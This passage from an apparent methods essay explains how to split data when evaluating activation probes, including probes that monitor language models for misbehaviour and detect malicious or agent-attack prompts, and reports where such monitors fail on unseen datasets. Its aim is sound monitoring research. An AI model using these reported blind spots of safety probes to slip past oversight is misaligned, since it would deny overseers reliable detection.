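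Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) based their argument on this second risk in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They wanted to estimate the accuracy of a single map of a fixed area. They treated an existing map of forest biomass in the Amazon basin, 928 by 1,642 kilometres, as the truth. In each of 500 repetitions, they sampled 500 one-kilometre cells, trained a random forest on 28 environmental variables, and compared several estimates of the model's error with its actual error over the whole map.

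When the sample covered the region evenly or at random, ordinary cross-validation was nearly unbiased. The two spatial methods overestimated the error under every sampling design. One of them excluded all training points within 350 kilometres of the test point. For a test point well inside the region, this removed a circle of about 385,000 square kilometres, a quarter of the region. With an evenly spread sample, hardly any cell on the real map is that far from a training point, so predicting the test points was much harder than predicting the map.

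When the sample was clustered, random folds underestimated the error because every test point had close neighbours in training, while most of the map did not. The spatial methods overestimated the error by an even larger amount. Wadoux and colleagues did not test folds made of the sampled clusters, but they expected these to be too pessimistic as well. Instead of choosing folds, they prefer to draw a new probability sample, in which every cell has a known chance of selection. Some of its points will be close to training points, but only as often as cells on the map are.

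The results of the two simulations conflict less than the papers' conclusions do, because the simulations define the true error differently. Roberts and colleagues measured the error on new landscapes, and Wadoux and colleagues measured it on the area they had sampled. Each group favoured the method that suited the error it measured.

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, repeated the Amazon experiment with more sampling designs and treated the two targets as ends of a continuum. Their method measures how far the cells of the map are from the nearest training point, then builds folds in which test points are about as far from their nearest training points. It gave reliable estimates for random, uneven and clustered samples. When the map covered a different region from the training data, every form of cross-validation,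 including their own, overestimated performance.

Probing studies could also use this check. A researcher could measure the distance from each unlabelled activation in real use to its nearest training row, then do the same for each test row in a proposed split. If the test rows are much closer to training rows than the activations from real use are, the split is too easy. A few strong directions can dominate distances between activations, so the data may need rescaling first.

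### Probing claims that a row-level split can support

The most modest claim a probing study can make is that a probe can decode a property from a fixed set of activations. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* makes such a claim about position, and a random split by row is a suitable test of it. How informative the result is depends on the labels. An agent's position changes from step to step, so a probe can't predict it just by recognising the episode. But if every wording of a question has the same label, a probe can score well by recognising the question, and a high score shows little about the concept named in the paper.

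A row-level split can also suit predictions within a family of prompts. For example, a tutoring service might have a fixed bank of questions that students put to a language model in their own words. The model may answer one wording of a question correctly and another incorrectly, so a probe that predicts its mistakes would be useful. A probe that predicts the correct answer would not, because the service already has an answer key. The training set for the useful probe should include other wordings of the test questions, because the service would have them in practice.

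Monitoring known users is the most practical case for a random split by row. A user may attempt fraud in one message and not in the next, so their past labels do not determine the label of a new message. A fully random split is still not quite right, because it can train on messages that would not be available in practice. If a user has 100 labelled messages, five-fold cross-validation trains on about 80 of them, including later messages and others from the same conversation, while a new message may come with only five earlier labelled messages. Training on a user's first few messages and testing on later conversations would match this situation better.

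Labelling a random sample of current traffic would be the closest equivalent to Wadoux's probability sample. New and familiar users would then appear in their true proportions, so there would be no need to choose between folds. But the labelling would be expensive, especially if the behaviour is so rare that a random sample contains almost none of it.

### Claims about new sources

Most probing papers make a broader claim, such as that a model represents truth or the presence of a security flaw. Such a claim also covers statements and programs outside the dataset. In the notation used earlier, it means that many sources share a direction s. A row-level test can't distinguish a shared direction from a separate vector c for each source with a label attached.

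Ecologists who defend random folds for some purposes make an exception for explanation. Roberts and colleagues consider blocks necessary when the aim is to identify causes, even if all the data come from one place. Linnenbrink and colleagues limit their recommendations to prediction and say that modelling for explanation probably needs folds that force extrapolation. The claim that a model represents X is closer to an explanation than to a forecast for a fixed map, so matching the split to the claim means using a grouped split.

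Deployed monitors rarely match the conditions of a row-level test. A service keeps gaining users, and its staff can label only some of their messages. Examples of the behaviour being monitored may be even scarcer. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) considers a future in which developers have thousands of examples of good behaviour from a model but only one to three confirmed examples of misbehaviour. Three examples can cover at most three users or tasks, so nearly every future case will come from a user or task with no positive example in training.

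A history of clean messages can make detection harder. In a difference-of-means probe, each of a user's clean messages subtracts a little of that user's cluster vector c from w. If the user supplies m of the n₋ negative rows, the score of their first bad message falls by (m/n₋)·|c|². The drop is small unless the user accounts for a large share of the data. It could go unnoticed with a random split, because users with several bad messages would have some in training and some in the test set. It would also go unnoticed with a grouped split, which removes the clean history from training. To test for a first offence by a known user, a researcher would keep the user's clean messages in training and hold out all the bad ones.

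The choice of test data can also change which training method looks better. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam probes on emails, using one to ten positive examples and either an equal number of negatives or 1,750. Among the five best probes, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 on average on held-out emails from the same collection. They also raised recall, the share of spam caught when the probe wrongly flags 1% of legitimate messages, by 0.093. On a separate set of text messages, AUROC rose by only 0.012 and recall fell by 0.031. The text messages differ from the emails in more than their senders, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of new users, but it shows that a test on data from the training collection can favour a method with no clear advantage on other data.

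### Authors and users as clusters

Some language researchers already treat the author as the unit to hold out. In *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, Cao, Go and colleagues (2026) compared how human and machine writing changes over the years. They collected 6,086 documents by 412 people: 100 academics, 195 Reddit users and 117 journalists. For each person, they had three language models write a series of texts with the same topics, lengths and dates.

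Cao and colleagues trained random forests on features of the text, not activations, but the splitting problem is the same. The main features measure how irregularly 20 traits, such as sentiment and readability, vary from year to year. They used five folds grouped by author to prevent leakage, and reported an accuracy of 94% and an AUROC of 0.98 from this variability alone. Those figures therefore measure performance on authors who were not in the training data, as a claim about human and machine writing in general requires.

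A row-level split may not have raised these scores. A human series and its machine-written counterparts share topics but have opposite labels. Suppose a human series has three counterparts, and one of the four series is tested while the other three are in training. A − D is then −3 if the tested series is human and +1 if it is machine-written. Any leak through the shared topics would push both kinds towards the "machine" label, lowering accuracy on human writing and raising it on machine writing. The effect could be small, because the year-to-year features may remove much of what the series share.

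The case for grouping is clearer for probes that read a user's own attributes from a conversation, such as age or native language. The attribute is the same in nearly all of a user's messages, so these probes resemble Saeb's diagnostic classifiers. If messages from one user are in both the training and test sets, the probe can succeed by recognising that user's hobby or favourite phrase. The operator could look up the label for users in the training data, so the useful test is on users who are not in it.

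## The case for keeping each source in one fold

When a dataset contains six wordings of one question, a probe that has learned to recognise that question can get all six rows right. Many researchers therefore treat the source, here the question, as the unit of evidence and keep all of its rows in one fold. Every test source is then new to the probe, which is necessary for any claim about new questions, programs or users.

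Keeping each source in one fold works even when a researcher can't tell whether leakage would raise or lower the score, because it leaves no labelled rows in training from the same source as a test row. The rule also does little harm on average when it isn't needed. If rows from one source were no more alike than other rows, a grouped split would be equivalent to a random split, with the same expected score. The main exception to the rule is a claim about sources already in the training data, such as fraud detection for existing customers.

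### From sources to folds

Grouping rows by source depends on information that is easy to record when someone creates a row and hard to recover later. A row made from a paraphrased question needs the identifiers of the original question, the template and any names inserted into it. A row made from a program or conversation needs the identifiers of that program or conversation and its author. If several rows come from different tokens of one text, each row also needs the text's identifier.

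The researcher then chooses the grouping key, the identifier that determines which rows stay together. The right key for a dataset depends on how the classifier will be used. Baygin and colleagues give the example of a dataset with scans of both eyes of each patient. If the classifier will diagnose new patients, the key must be the patient. If doctors will use it to predict the state of a patient's second eye after examining the first, the key can be the eye.

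The next step is to divide the sources into folds, before anyone paraphrases or translates them. Each new version then goes in the same fold as its source. Splitting afterward is safe only if every version still carries its source's identifier, which can get lost when someone filters out failed paraphrases or merges files. Splitting first also makes a less obvious leak easier to avoid. Prompts that ask a language model for paraphrases often include a few examples, and if those come from test questions, their wording can end up in the training set.

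Software defaults can split a source across folds. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, part of the user guide to a popular Python library, warns that the function train_test_split can balance labels but cannot account for groups. The library's k-fold splitter takes rows in their stored order unless the user turns on shuffling. If a dataset is sorted by question, the stored order keeps most paraphrase families together by accident, and shuffling creates the leak by spreading them across folds.

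A saved list of fold assignments avoids such accidents and lets every layer, baseline and subspace fit use the same folds. The choice of layer and the resampling for confidence intervals need to use the same grouping key. Korkmaz's R package bioLeak stores the assignments with the grouping variables and a hash, a short code that identifies the split plan. When it compares a leaky analysis with a guarded one, it reports a significance test only if both used the same folds, because otherwise the difference could come from the folds.

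Before training, the researcher counts the sources that cross. If S_train and S_test are the sets of source identifiers on the two sides, then

|S_train ∩ S_test| = 0

must hold in every fold. The count should use the final table of activations, because a script may have sorted or dropped rows after someone worked out the key. It is also worth counting the other recorded identifiers. Templates that cross don't invalidate a split by question, but they show that the score can't support a claim about new templates.

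### Relatives that the key misses

Two benchmark authors may copy the same question from one website and give it different identifiers. If the copies land in different folds, the count of sources that appear in more than one fold would still be zero, so the researcher also has to search for near-duplicates. As Korkmaz notes, such a search depends on how the researcher represents the examples, what counts as a match and how similar two examples must be.

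Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, kept all versions of a prompt on the same side of the train-test split. They studied whether safety filters for image generators treat English dialects unequally, using 4,616 prompts in standard American English and a version of each in five dialects. To retrain a text filter, they put about nine-tenths of the base prompts, with their dialect versions, in training and the rest in the test set. They also balanced the split across 20 content categories, so that each had between 9.7% and 10.4% of its prompts in the test set. The filter takes text as input and isn't a probe on activations, but the same method would work for a probing dataset.

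No base prompt or exact text appeared in both the training and test splits. Kim and colleagues then measured the overlap of 5-grams, which are sequences of five consecutive items, usually words. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of 5-grams two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. The highest value between a training prompt and a test prompt in standard English was 0.68, for a single pair.

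That is a close match if the 5-grams consist of words. A 60-word prompt contains 56 of them, and replacing one word in the middle changes five. Two replacements far apart would leave 46 shared 5-grams out of 66, a similarity of 0.70. One such pair among some 460 test prompts would hardly change the score. But the audit gives only the maximum, so it doesn't show how many pairs came close to it.

Matching 5-grams also finds copied wording better than shared meaning, since two people describing the same photograph might never use the same five words in a row. Sentence embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes to represent meaning, would catch more such paraphrases but also produce more false matches.

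When a match is real, the simplest remedy is to treat the two sources as one and reassign the folds. Searching the activations is useful for finding exact copies but riskier for finding near copies. If the model represents the concept strongly, rows with the same label will have similar activations for that reason alone, and merging them could put nearly all the positive rows in one fold.

### Sources of unequal size and label balance

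Suppose a dataset has seven sources, one with 400 rows and six with 100 each. GroupKFold, scikit-learn's basic grouped splitter, never divides a source, so one of five folds must contain at least 400 of the 1,000 rows. By default it balances the folds' row counts as closely as it can, which here gives folds of 400, 200, 200, 100 and 100.

With shuffling, GroupKFold instead equalises the number of sources per fold and ignores their sizes, so two folds get two sources and three get one. If the largest source shares a fold with a smaller one, that fold has 500 rows, and the probe tested on it trains on only half the data.

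Folds can also end up with different mixes of labels. If each user in a dataset is always honest or always fraudulent, GroupKFold may put most of the fraudulent users in one fold. StratifiedGroupKFold also keeps sources whole but tries to give every fold the same mix of labels. It starts with the sources whose labels are most uneven and puts each one in the fold that keeps the mix most similar across folds.

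Because the method never revises an earlier placement, it can produce folds that are less balanced than necessary. The guide's example has six sources of three rows each. Two sources have no positive rows, two have one, and two have two. A better pairing would give each of three folds two positive rows, but the method produces folds with one, two and three. Changing the random seed may not help much, since shuffling only reorders sources whose labels are equally uneven.

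scikit-learn's *StratifiedGroupKFold* page specifies at least as many sources as folds. If fewer sources than folds contain a class, no method can put that class in every fold without splitting a source. When all the sources have similar label proportions, as matched pairs do, the scikit-learn guide recommends plain GroupKFold.

Leave-one-group-out makes each source its own fold. Each probe trains on nearly all the data, and the researcher gets a separate score for each source, but 100 sources require 100 probes. If all of a source's examples have the same label, its AUROC is undefined because there are no positive–negative pairs to rank.

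Pooling the test scores from all the probes solves that problem, but a probe with no signal could then get an AUROC below 0.5, much as in Kohavi's example of predicting the majority label. If there are too many sources for leave-one-group-out, GroupShuffleSplit can test on random sets of sources, though it may pick some repeatedly and never pick others.

Unequal folds do make an average score harder to interpret. In the example with seven sources, suppose the probe is right on 95% of rows from the large source and 65% of rows from each small one. Its accuracy is 77% if every row counts equally and 69% if every source does. Averaging the five default folds gives 71%, because that average weights neither rows nor sources equally.

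Baygin and colleagues explain that the row-weighted figure describes a random row from a new source, while the source-weighted figure describes the average new source. When sources differ in size, they advise reporting both figures, along with the result for each source. The folds can remain unequal.

### Keys inside larger keys

Each token belongs to a response, each response to a question, and each question to a template. Grouping by template keeps all of a template's questions, responses and tokens in the same fold. Grouping only by response can leave other responses to a test question in the training set.

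The right grouping key is the highest level that the claim covers. A claim about new questions in familiar templates requires grouping by question, while one about new templates requires grouping by template. The same applies to functions within repositories and runs within agent tasks.

Grouping at a higher level than the claim requires reduces the number of units. With five templates of 200 questions each, grouping by question gives 1,000 units, but grouping by template gives only five. Baygin and colleagues make the same point about medical images, where 10,000 images from three hospitals provide only three tests of how well a classifier works at a new hospital. With so few units, they consider the separate result for each hospital more informative than a narrow interval computed from the number of images. A study can also report results at two levels, but they advise against averaging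 the two because each describes a different situation.

### Keys that cross

Sometimes neither key contains the other. If each prompt occurs with several names and each name with several prompts, grouping by prompt leaves the names on both sides, and grouping by name leaves the prompts on both sides. One solution is to merge all rows that share either key, directly or through other rows:

| Row | Prompt | Name | Merged group |
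|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1 | Ana | 1 |
| 2 | P1 | Ben | 1 |
| 3 | P2 | Ben | 1 |
| 4 | P3 | Cleo | 2 |

Rows 1 and 2 share a prompt, and rows 2 and 3 share a name. Rows 1 and 3 share neither, but putting them on different sides of the split would separate row 2 from a row it shares a prompt or name with. The three rows therefore form a connected component, a set in which every row can be reached from every other through shared prompts or names. Row 4 is a component by itself.

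To find the components, a program starts with every row in its own group. Then, for each prompt and each name, it merges all the groups that contain it. The final group numbers can serve as the key in GroupKFold. Korkmaz's package also has a mode that applies several constraints at once, such as keeping patients and laboratory batches together.

A single extra row can make this approach unusable. A fifth row with prompt P3 and the name Ana would connect row 4 to the others, leaving one component that can't be divided between training and test. A full grid, in which every prompt occurs with every name, always forms one component.

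The alternative is to hold out both factors and discard the mixed rows. Suppose a researcher reserves 20% of the prompts and 20% of the entities (names, places or whatever else fills the prompts) for testing. In a full grid, the rows divide as follows:

| | Training entities (80%) | Reserved entities (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts (80%) | 64% of rows, for training | 16% unused |
| Reserved prompts (20%) | 16% unused | 4% of rows, for testing |

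If each of 100 prompts is paired with each of 100 entities, holding out 20 prompts and 20 entities gives 6,400 training rows, 400 test rows and 3,200 unused rows. The test rows share the same 20 prompts and 20 entities, so they amount to far fewer than 400 independent examples. Adding a third factor with the same 80/20 split would leave 51.2% of the rows for training and 0.8% for testing.

Rotating which prompts and entities are held out recovers some of the loss. If the researcher divides the prompts into five parts and the entities into five parts, there are 25 ways to hold out one part of each. Training a probe for each combination tests every row once, with a probe that saw neither its prompt nor its entity in training. It is also worth scoring each probe's unused rows separately, to measure how well it does when only the prompt or only the entity is new.

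Biologists who predict whether two proteins interact distinguish test pairs by whether their proteins also occur in training pairs. Each example is a pair of proteins, and each protein can occur in many pairs. In 2012 Yungki Park and Edward Marcotte proposed three classes of test pairs. In class C1 both proteins also occur in training pairs, in C2 only one does, and in C3 neither does.

*SPRINT*, which introduces a later prediction method, compares five methods on their data. Performance was nearly the same under ordinary cross-validation as in C1, but it fell in C2 and fell further in C3. Ordinary cross-validation amounts to a C1 test because most of its test pairs contain two proteins already seen in training.

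*Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* reports that another method's AUROC on yeast proteins fell from 0.82 in both ordinary cross-validation and C1 to 0.62 in C2 and 0.61 in C3. Almost all of the loss came from making just one of the two proteins new. But a probing study that groups by only one of two crossed keys can't assume the same pattern, because how much a familiar entity helps predict the label depends on how the two are connected.

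### Invented identifiers in cybersecurity answers

In an extreme case, the entity alone almost determines the label. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) studied hallucinations, fluent but false statements by a language model. They asked how much the activations add to what a classifier can predict from the prompt and output.

In their open-ended task, the model receives the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and has to supply its identifier from one of two public catalogues. A response counts as an error if it contains an identifier that is in neither catalogue and wasn't copied from the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of their two models, gave 8,664 usable responses to 1,508 prompts, and 693 of those responses (8%) were errors.

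Li and colleagues generated six responses per prompt and kept each prompt's responses in one fold. This kept prompts from appearing in both the training and test data, but some invented identifiers still appeared in both. If the model invents the same identifier in answer to two prompts, both responses are errors, and a classifier trained on one can recognise the other. The 693 errors involved only 238 invented identifiers, though some of the repeats were probably in responses to the same prompt.

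A logistic regression that saw only the identifiers reached an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.929 for the full text of the response and 0.944 for the activations averaged over the identifier tokens. Adding the activations to a classifier that combined all the other information raised AUROC only from 0.9889 to 0.9905.

Memorisation may not explain all of the 0.983. The regression also used fragments of identifiers, so it could have learned which number patterns look wrong, and that might carry over to new identifiers. A test in which no identifier appears in both the training and test splits would help to separate the two explanations. It would also be more useful, since anyone with the catalogue can look up a known identifier without a probe.

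Li and colleagues linked all responses that shared a prompt or an identifier and planned to assign each connected group to a single fold. They decided in advance not to estimate a score if the largest group contained more than 20% of the responses or if there were fewer than 25 groups. With five equal folds, a group above 20% would not fit in any fold, and 25 groups would give an average of five per fold.

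The data failed both conditions. The 889 identifiers linked the responses into 17 components, and the largest contained 8,595 responses (99.2%). Only 69 responses were outside it, so no number of folds would have given usable training and test sets. Li and colleagues stopped there and reported that they had no valid estimate for unseen identifiers. The exact limits are a matter of judgement, but setting them in advance removes the temptation to drop a key when it gives an inconvenient split.

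They also tried two looser groupings. In one, they divided the identifiers into five vocabulary blocks by a fixed rule that ignored the labels, and tested on each block in turn. A response can mention identifiers from several blocks, so they relabelled each response using only the identifiers in its block and averaged the activations over those tokens. This left 6,085 responses.

AUROC fell to 0.832 for the activations and to 0.809 for the combined classifier without them. Unseen identifiers may have caused the drop, but the labels and activations had changed as well, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

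The other grouping connected prompts only through invented identifiers. It gave 1,283 components, the largest with 4.6% of the responses, so the data was easy to split into folds. Adding activations raised AUROC by 0.014, compared with 0.0016 in the main analysis, but the resulting classifier did not reliably beat the identifiers alone. Genuine identifiers could still appear in more than one fold. The grouping also depends on the labels, because a response counts as an error when it contains an invented identifier, and Li and colleagues don't know which way this biases the result.

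A correct grouped split can still leave duplicates in both the training and test data. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues turned each identifier into a sentence stating that it exists in the catalogue, and trained a probe on the activations for these sentences. They kept every sentence in the fold of its original response, but the 10,168 rows contained only 870 distinct sentences. As a result, about 93% to 94% of the test rows had an exact copy in training, necessarily with the same label.

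After the sentence scores for each response were combined, the AUROC was 0.978, up from 0.944 with the original activations. Memorisation of the sentences may explain the increase. The paper acknowledges this possibility but does not separate memorisation from generalisation. Counting duplicate texts as well as prompts revealed the problem.

A two-factor holdout could still be used on data like these. If every response contained one identifier, reserving 20% of the prompts and 20% of the identifiers would give about 350 test responses, 28 of them errors. Rotating through the 25 combinations would test every response. Responses with several identifiers would need another rule, such as testing only those whose identifiers are all reserved, which would leave some untested.

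### Fewer examples and missing keys

Grouping rows by a single key, such as the source question, does not remove any of them. If 600 rows are wordings of 100 questions, the dataset contains only 100 questions whether or not the rows are grouped, and the extra wordings still help to average out noise.

Grouping leaves less data for training. With five folds, each probe learns from 80 questions, while a final probe trained on all the data would learn from 100, so the grouped score slightly underestimates the final probe's performance. Ten folds would raise the number to 90, and linear probes are quick enough to train many times. Holding out both of two crossed keys leaves each probe only 64% of the rows to train on, and the labels of some rows go unused.

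Having too few positive sources is a more serious limit. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 120 independent observations, 20 of them positive. A test set with 15% of the data contains about three positives, so each additional miss lowers recall by about 33 percentage points. When rows are clustered by source, the relevant count is the number of sources with a positive row. Li and colleagues' 693 errors came from 345 prompts, or about 69 prompts per fold, which is plenty. Hundreds of positive rows from four users would not be enough for a reliable score on new users, however the researcher split them, and adding paraphrases of those rows would not fix this.

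Missing keys are harder to deal with, and published datasets often omit the user, the original document or the prompt that generated an example. Researchers can sometimes reconstruct these from file names, web links and timestamps. If the exact source is still unknown but clearly falls within a larger unit, such as one file per template, they can group by that unit. This gives fewer and more varied groups and may make the test harder than the claim requires, but it keeps related rows from appearing in both training and test sets.

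When there is no such unit, the researcher can group texts by similarity instead, linking every pair above a chosen threshold and treating each connected component as one source. The threshold needs care because links form chains. One text may resemble a second, which resembles a third, until most of the dataset is in one component, much as shared identifiers joined 99.2% of Li and colleagues' responses.

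Trying several thresholds gives some idea of how much the missing key matters. If the score hardly moves as the groups grow, similar wording is probably not inflating it. If the score drops steadily, a result from a row-level split is suspect, although larger groups also make the test set less like the training set, which can itself lower the score.

A search for similar text can miss messages by the same user, because someone who writes about cooking one day and tax the next may repeat few phrases but still have a recognisable style. If the researcher can't tell who wrote each message, the score supports a claim about new messages from the same collection, an unknown number of which come from users in the training data.

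## The case for holding out whole datasets

Splitting by question or user can still put items from the same benchmark in both the training and test sets. These items tend to share a length, a layout, a range of topics and a small group of authors. Researchers who hold out whole datasets argue that new items from a familiar benchmark still overstate a probe's performance, and that only an unseen dataset or format tests whether the probe has found the concept.

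Even a weak resemblance between rows of the same dataset can matter because so many rows share it. Suppose every row from a dataset carries a shared vector g, on top of the vector c of its own question. In a difference-of-means probe, g pushes a test row towards its correct label by (|g|²/n)·(A − D), where A and D now count the training rows from that dataset with the same label and with the opposite one. If a dataset has 10,000 rows, all positive, five-fold cross-validation puts about 8,000 of them in training for each test row, so A − D is about 8,000. For c, five paraphrases of the test question in training, all with the same answer, give a difference of 5, so g has the same effect as c if its squared length is only 1/1,600 as large. In a dataset with equal numbers of both labels, A − D is close to zero and this leak mostly disappears, though the positive examples may still have a style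 of their own.

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation trains a probe on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this with a new probe for each dataset.

### Seventeen datasets of malicious prompts

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied this method to probes that classify prompts as malicious or benign. The data came from 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Two of the datasets used the same system prompt, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 to hold out. Of these 17, six contained only malicious prompts, five contained only benign ones, and six contained both. The main probe was a logistic regression on the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, taken at the last token of the user's message.

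Ordinary five-fold cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996. Holding out whole datasets and pooling all the test scores gave 0.912. Fomin repeated the comparison on three other models, and across all four the AUROC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

Six datasets also had official test sets, which show what happens when the test items are new but the dataset is familiar:

| Dataset | Accuracy on its official test set | Accuracy with the whole dataset held out |
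|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the small gaps in the last two rows mean little. Sampling is unlikely to explain the larger gaps.

Eleven of the 17 datasets have a single label, so a probe can classify their examples correctly just by identifying the dataset. This may explain some of the drop in accuracy on held-out datasets, but accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five of the six datasets with both labels. The sixth is 95% malicious, and including it raises the average drop to 41.1 points.

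A prompt that occurs in two datasets stays in training when only one of them is held out, so leave-one-dataset-out doesn't eliminate leakage from duplicates, contrary to what Fomin writes. Fomin's audit put exact duplicates across datasets at 10.5%, all of them benign prompts. Removing them would probably lower the held-out score, consistent with Fomin's expectation that the gap would widen.

Datasets can also be similar without sharing any text. When Fomin held out whole categories of prompts, pooled AUROC fell by a further 0.028. The effect was largest for two collections of directly harmful requests. Accuracy on them was 71.1% when each was held out with the other still in training, and 44.6% when both were held out.

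### Dataset identity and coefficient retention

Fomin trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the final-layer activations, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. It reached 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate model that rewrites each activation as a long list of numbers, most of them zero and each meant to correspond to one concept. The malicious-prompt probe could therefore have used dataset identity as a shortcut, but these results don't show that it did.

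Fomin's retention measure looks for such use in the weights. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is left out. The retention of the feature is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ).

A feature might have a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, and weights of 1.9, 2.1 and 0.4 when each of three datasets is left out in turn. Its retention is the lowest of those three weights divided by the full weight, 0.4/2.0 or 0.2, so most of its weight depends on one dataset. A negative retention means that leaving out some dataset reverses the sign of the feature's weight.

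Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights in Llama were shortcuts, as were 22 of 50 in Gemma-3-27B. The count depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it is 7 at 0.3 and 28 at 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were much more active on malicious prompts than on benign ones in the combined data, so they would have looked like good features in a simple comparison of the two classes.

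Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is harmful. The measure takes the worst case over all the datasets, so it tends to fall as their number grows. Leaving out a dataset can also shift weight between two features that carry the same information, which lowers the retention of one while the probe's predictions hardly change. Removing all 14 shortcuts changed the average AUROC on held-out mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, and Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap.

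Another experiment removed the 16 directions that best distinguish the datasets. Accuracy on new datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions lowered it by 0.02 points. Removing directions that carried only dataset identity should not have lowered accuracy, so the information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies a malicious prompt. The effect varied widely between datasets, from a gain of 21.4 points on one to a loss of 34.4 on another. Six other corrections, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.7 points.

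### What the averages include

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) used the same method with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts, again on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared five probes. The simplest was linear and read only the last token of the user's message, while others combined activations from the whole message. The best average AUROC on held-out datasets was 0.918, compared with 0.998 in ordinary cross-validation.

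The 0.998 comes from the linear probe and the 0.918 from an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. On held-out datasets the linear probe averaged 0.814, a drop of 0.184, which is more than twice the 0.080 gap between the two headline figures.

The averages also cover different data. AUROC needs both labels, and only seven of the 29 datasets have both, so the held-out figure of 0.918 is an unweighted average of seven values. Each fold in the ordinary cross-validation contains prompts from all 29 datasets, so its AUROC includes many easy comparisons, such as a malicious email against a harmless Python exercise. The held-out figure compares only prompts from the same dataset, which are likely to be harder to tell apart. Some of the drop would therefore appear even if every dataset had appeared in training. Computing the cross-validated AUROC separately within the same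 seven datasets would remove this difference.

Pooling the scores from the seven held-out datasets gives a third AUROC, 0.810 for the attention probe and 0.796 for the linear one. The pooled figure compares prompts across datasets, including prompts scored by different probes. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even when each probe ranks its own dataset well. One of the five probes averaged 0.844 within datasets but 0.747 after pooling.

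Accuracy is the only one of these measures that covers all 29 datasets. Weighted by the number of prompts, it ranged from 77.5% to 82.1% across probes, compared with over 99% in ordinary cross-validation. Accuracy is the share of prompts the probe flags when a dataset contains only malicious prompts, and the share it does not flag when all the prompts are benign.

The standard deviation of accuracy across held-out datasets was 0.25 to 0.30. David and colleagues contrast this with 0.01 in ordinary cross-validation, but that figure is for AUROC and is in percentage points, so the two aren't directly comparable. Low variation is also expected in cross-validation because the five folds are random fifths of the same mixture.

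### The choice of dataset and threshold

Scores vary so much between held-out datasets that the result depends heavily on which ones researchers collect. On one held-out dataset of attacks on tool-using agents, the linear probe caught every malicious prompt, while another probe caught 6.6%. On a dataset of harmless function calls, the linear probe correctly passed 7.3% of the prompts and the attention probe 99.5%. A probe with a higher average over 29 datasets can still work much worse than another for a particular user. Results also depend on the language model. Fomin's probes detected 98.9% of the same agent attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none of them on Qwen-3.5-2B.

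All five of David and colleagues' probes did far worse than guessing on a held-out dataset of benign long conversations with tools, wrongly flagging more than 97% of the prompts. A likely reason is that the remaining training data included thousands of attacks on tool-using agents but no other benign dataset of this kind. Training on such data favors probes that treat the layout as a sign of an attack. In the algebra above, the related datasets make D large and A small. The same thing may have happened with Fomin's benign emails, since other datasets contained malicious ones. Holding out a dataset can thus create a shortcut that the full data would have corrected, much as holding out one scanning run upset the counterbalancing in Görgen and colleagues' example.

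This means the held-out score may not be the most accurate estimate for every operator. An operator whose users hold long conversations involving tools could add benign examples of such conversations to the training data, and the probe might then do well. The score of less than 3% is a reasonable warning for operators who can't add such examples or don't know to expect these conversations.

The other common complaint is that both studies use a fixed threshold, classifying a prompt as malicious when the probe's output exceeds 0.5. If all the scores on a new dataset are shifted down, a probe can rank the prompts correctly and still miss most of the malicious ones. Fomin found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across held-out datasets. David and colleagues defend the fixed threshold by arguing that an operator has no labelled examples from the new source to adjust it with.

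Shifted scores don't account for the whole loss. David and colleagues also set the threshold separately on each of the seven datasets so that the probe wrongly flagged 1% of the benign prompts. The linear probe still caught an average of only 38.9% of the malicious ones, compared with 97.4% in ordinary cross-validation, though that test again included the easier comparisons between datasets. Changing the threshold doesn't affect AUROC within a dataset, so the linear probe's 0.814 is also evidence that it failed to rank prompts correctly.

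### Lost shortcuts or a changed domain

The hardest objection to answer is that a probe can score poorly on a new dataset for at least two reasons. The probe may have relied on a feature of the old datasets that is missing from the new one. Or the new material may be different enough that the language model represents the concept less clearly there, or in another direction. Only the first reason implies that the scores on the old data were inflated.

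Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, isolated part of the second explanation. They reworded true and false statements from four benchmarks without changing their meaning, by adding typos or stray punctuation, moving clauses into an unusual order, and translating the statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses the label. Then they trained and tested new probes on each altered version, using ten language models.

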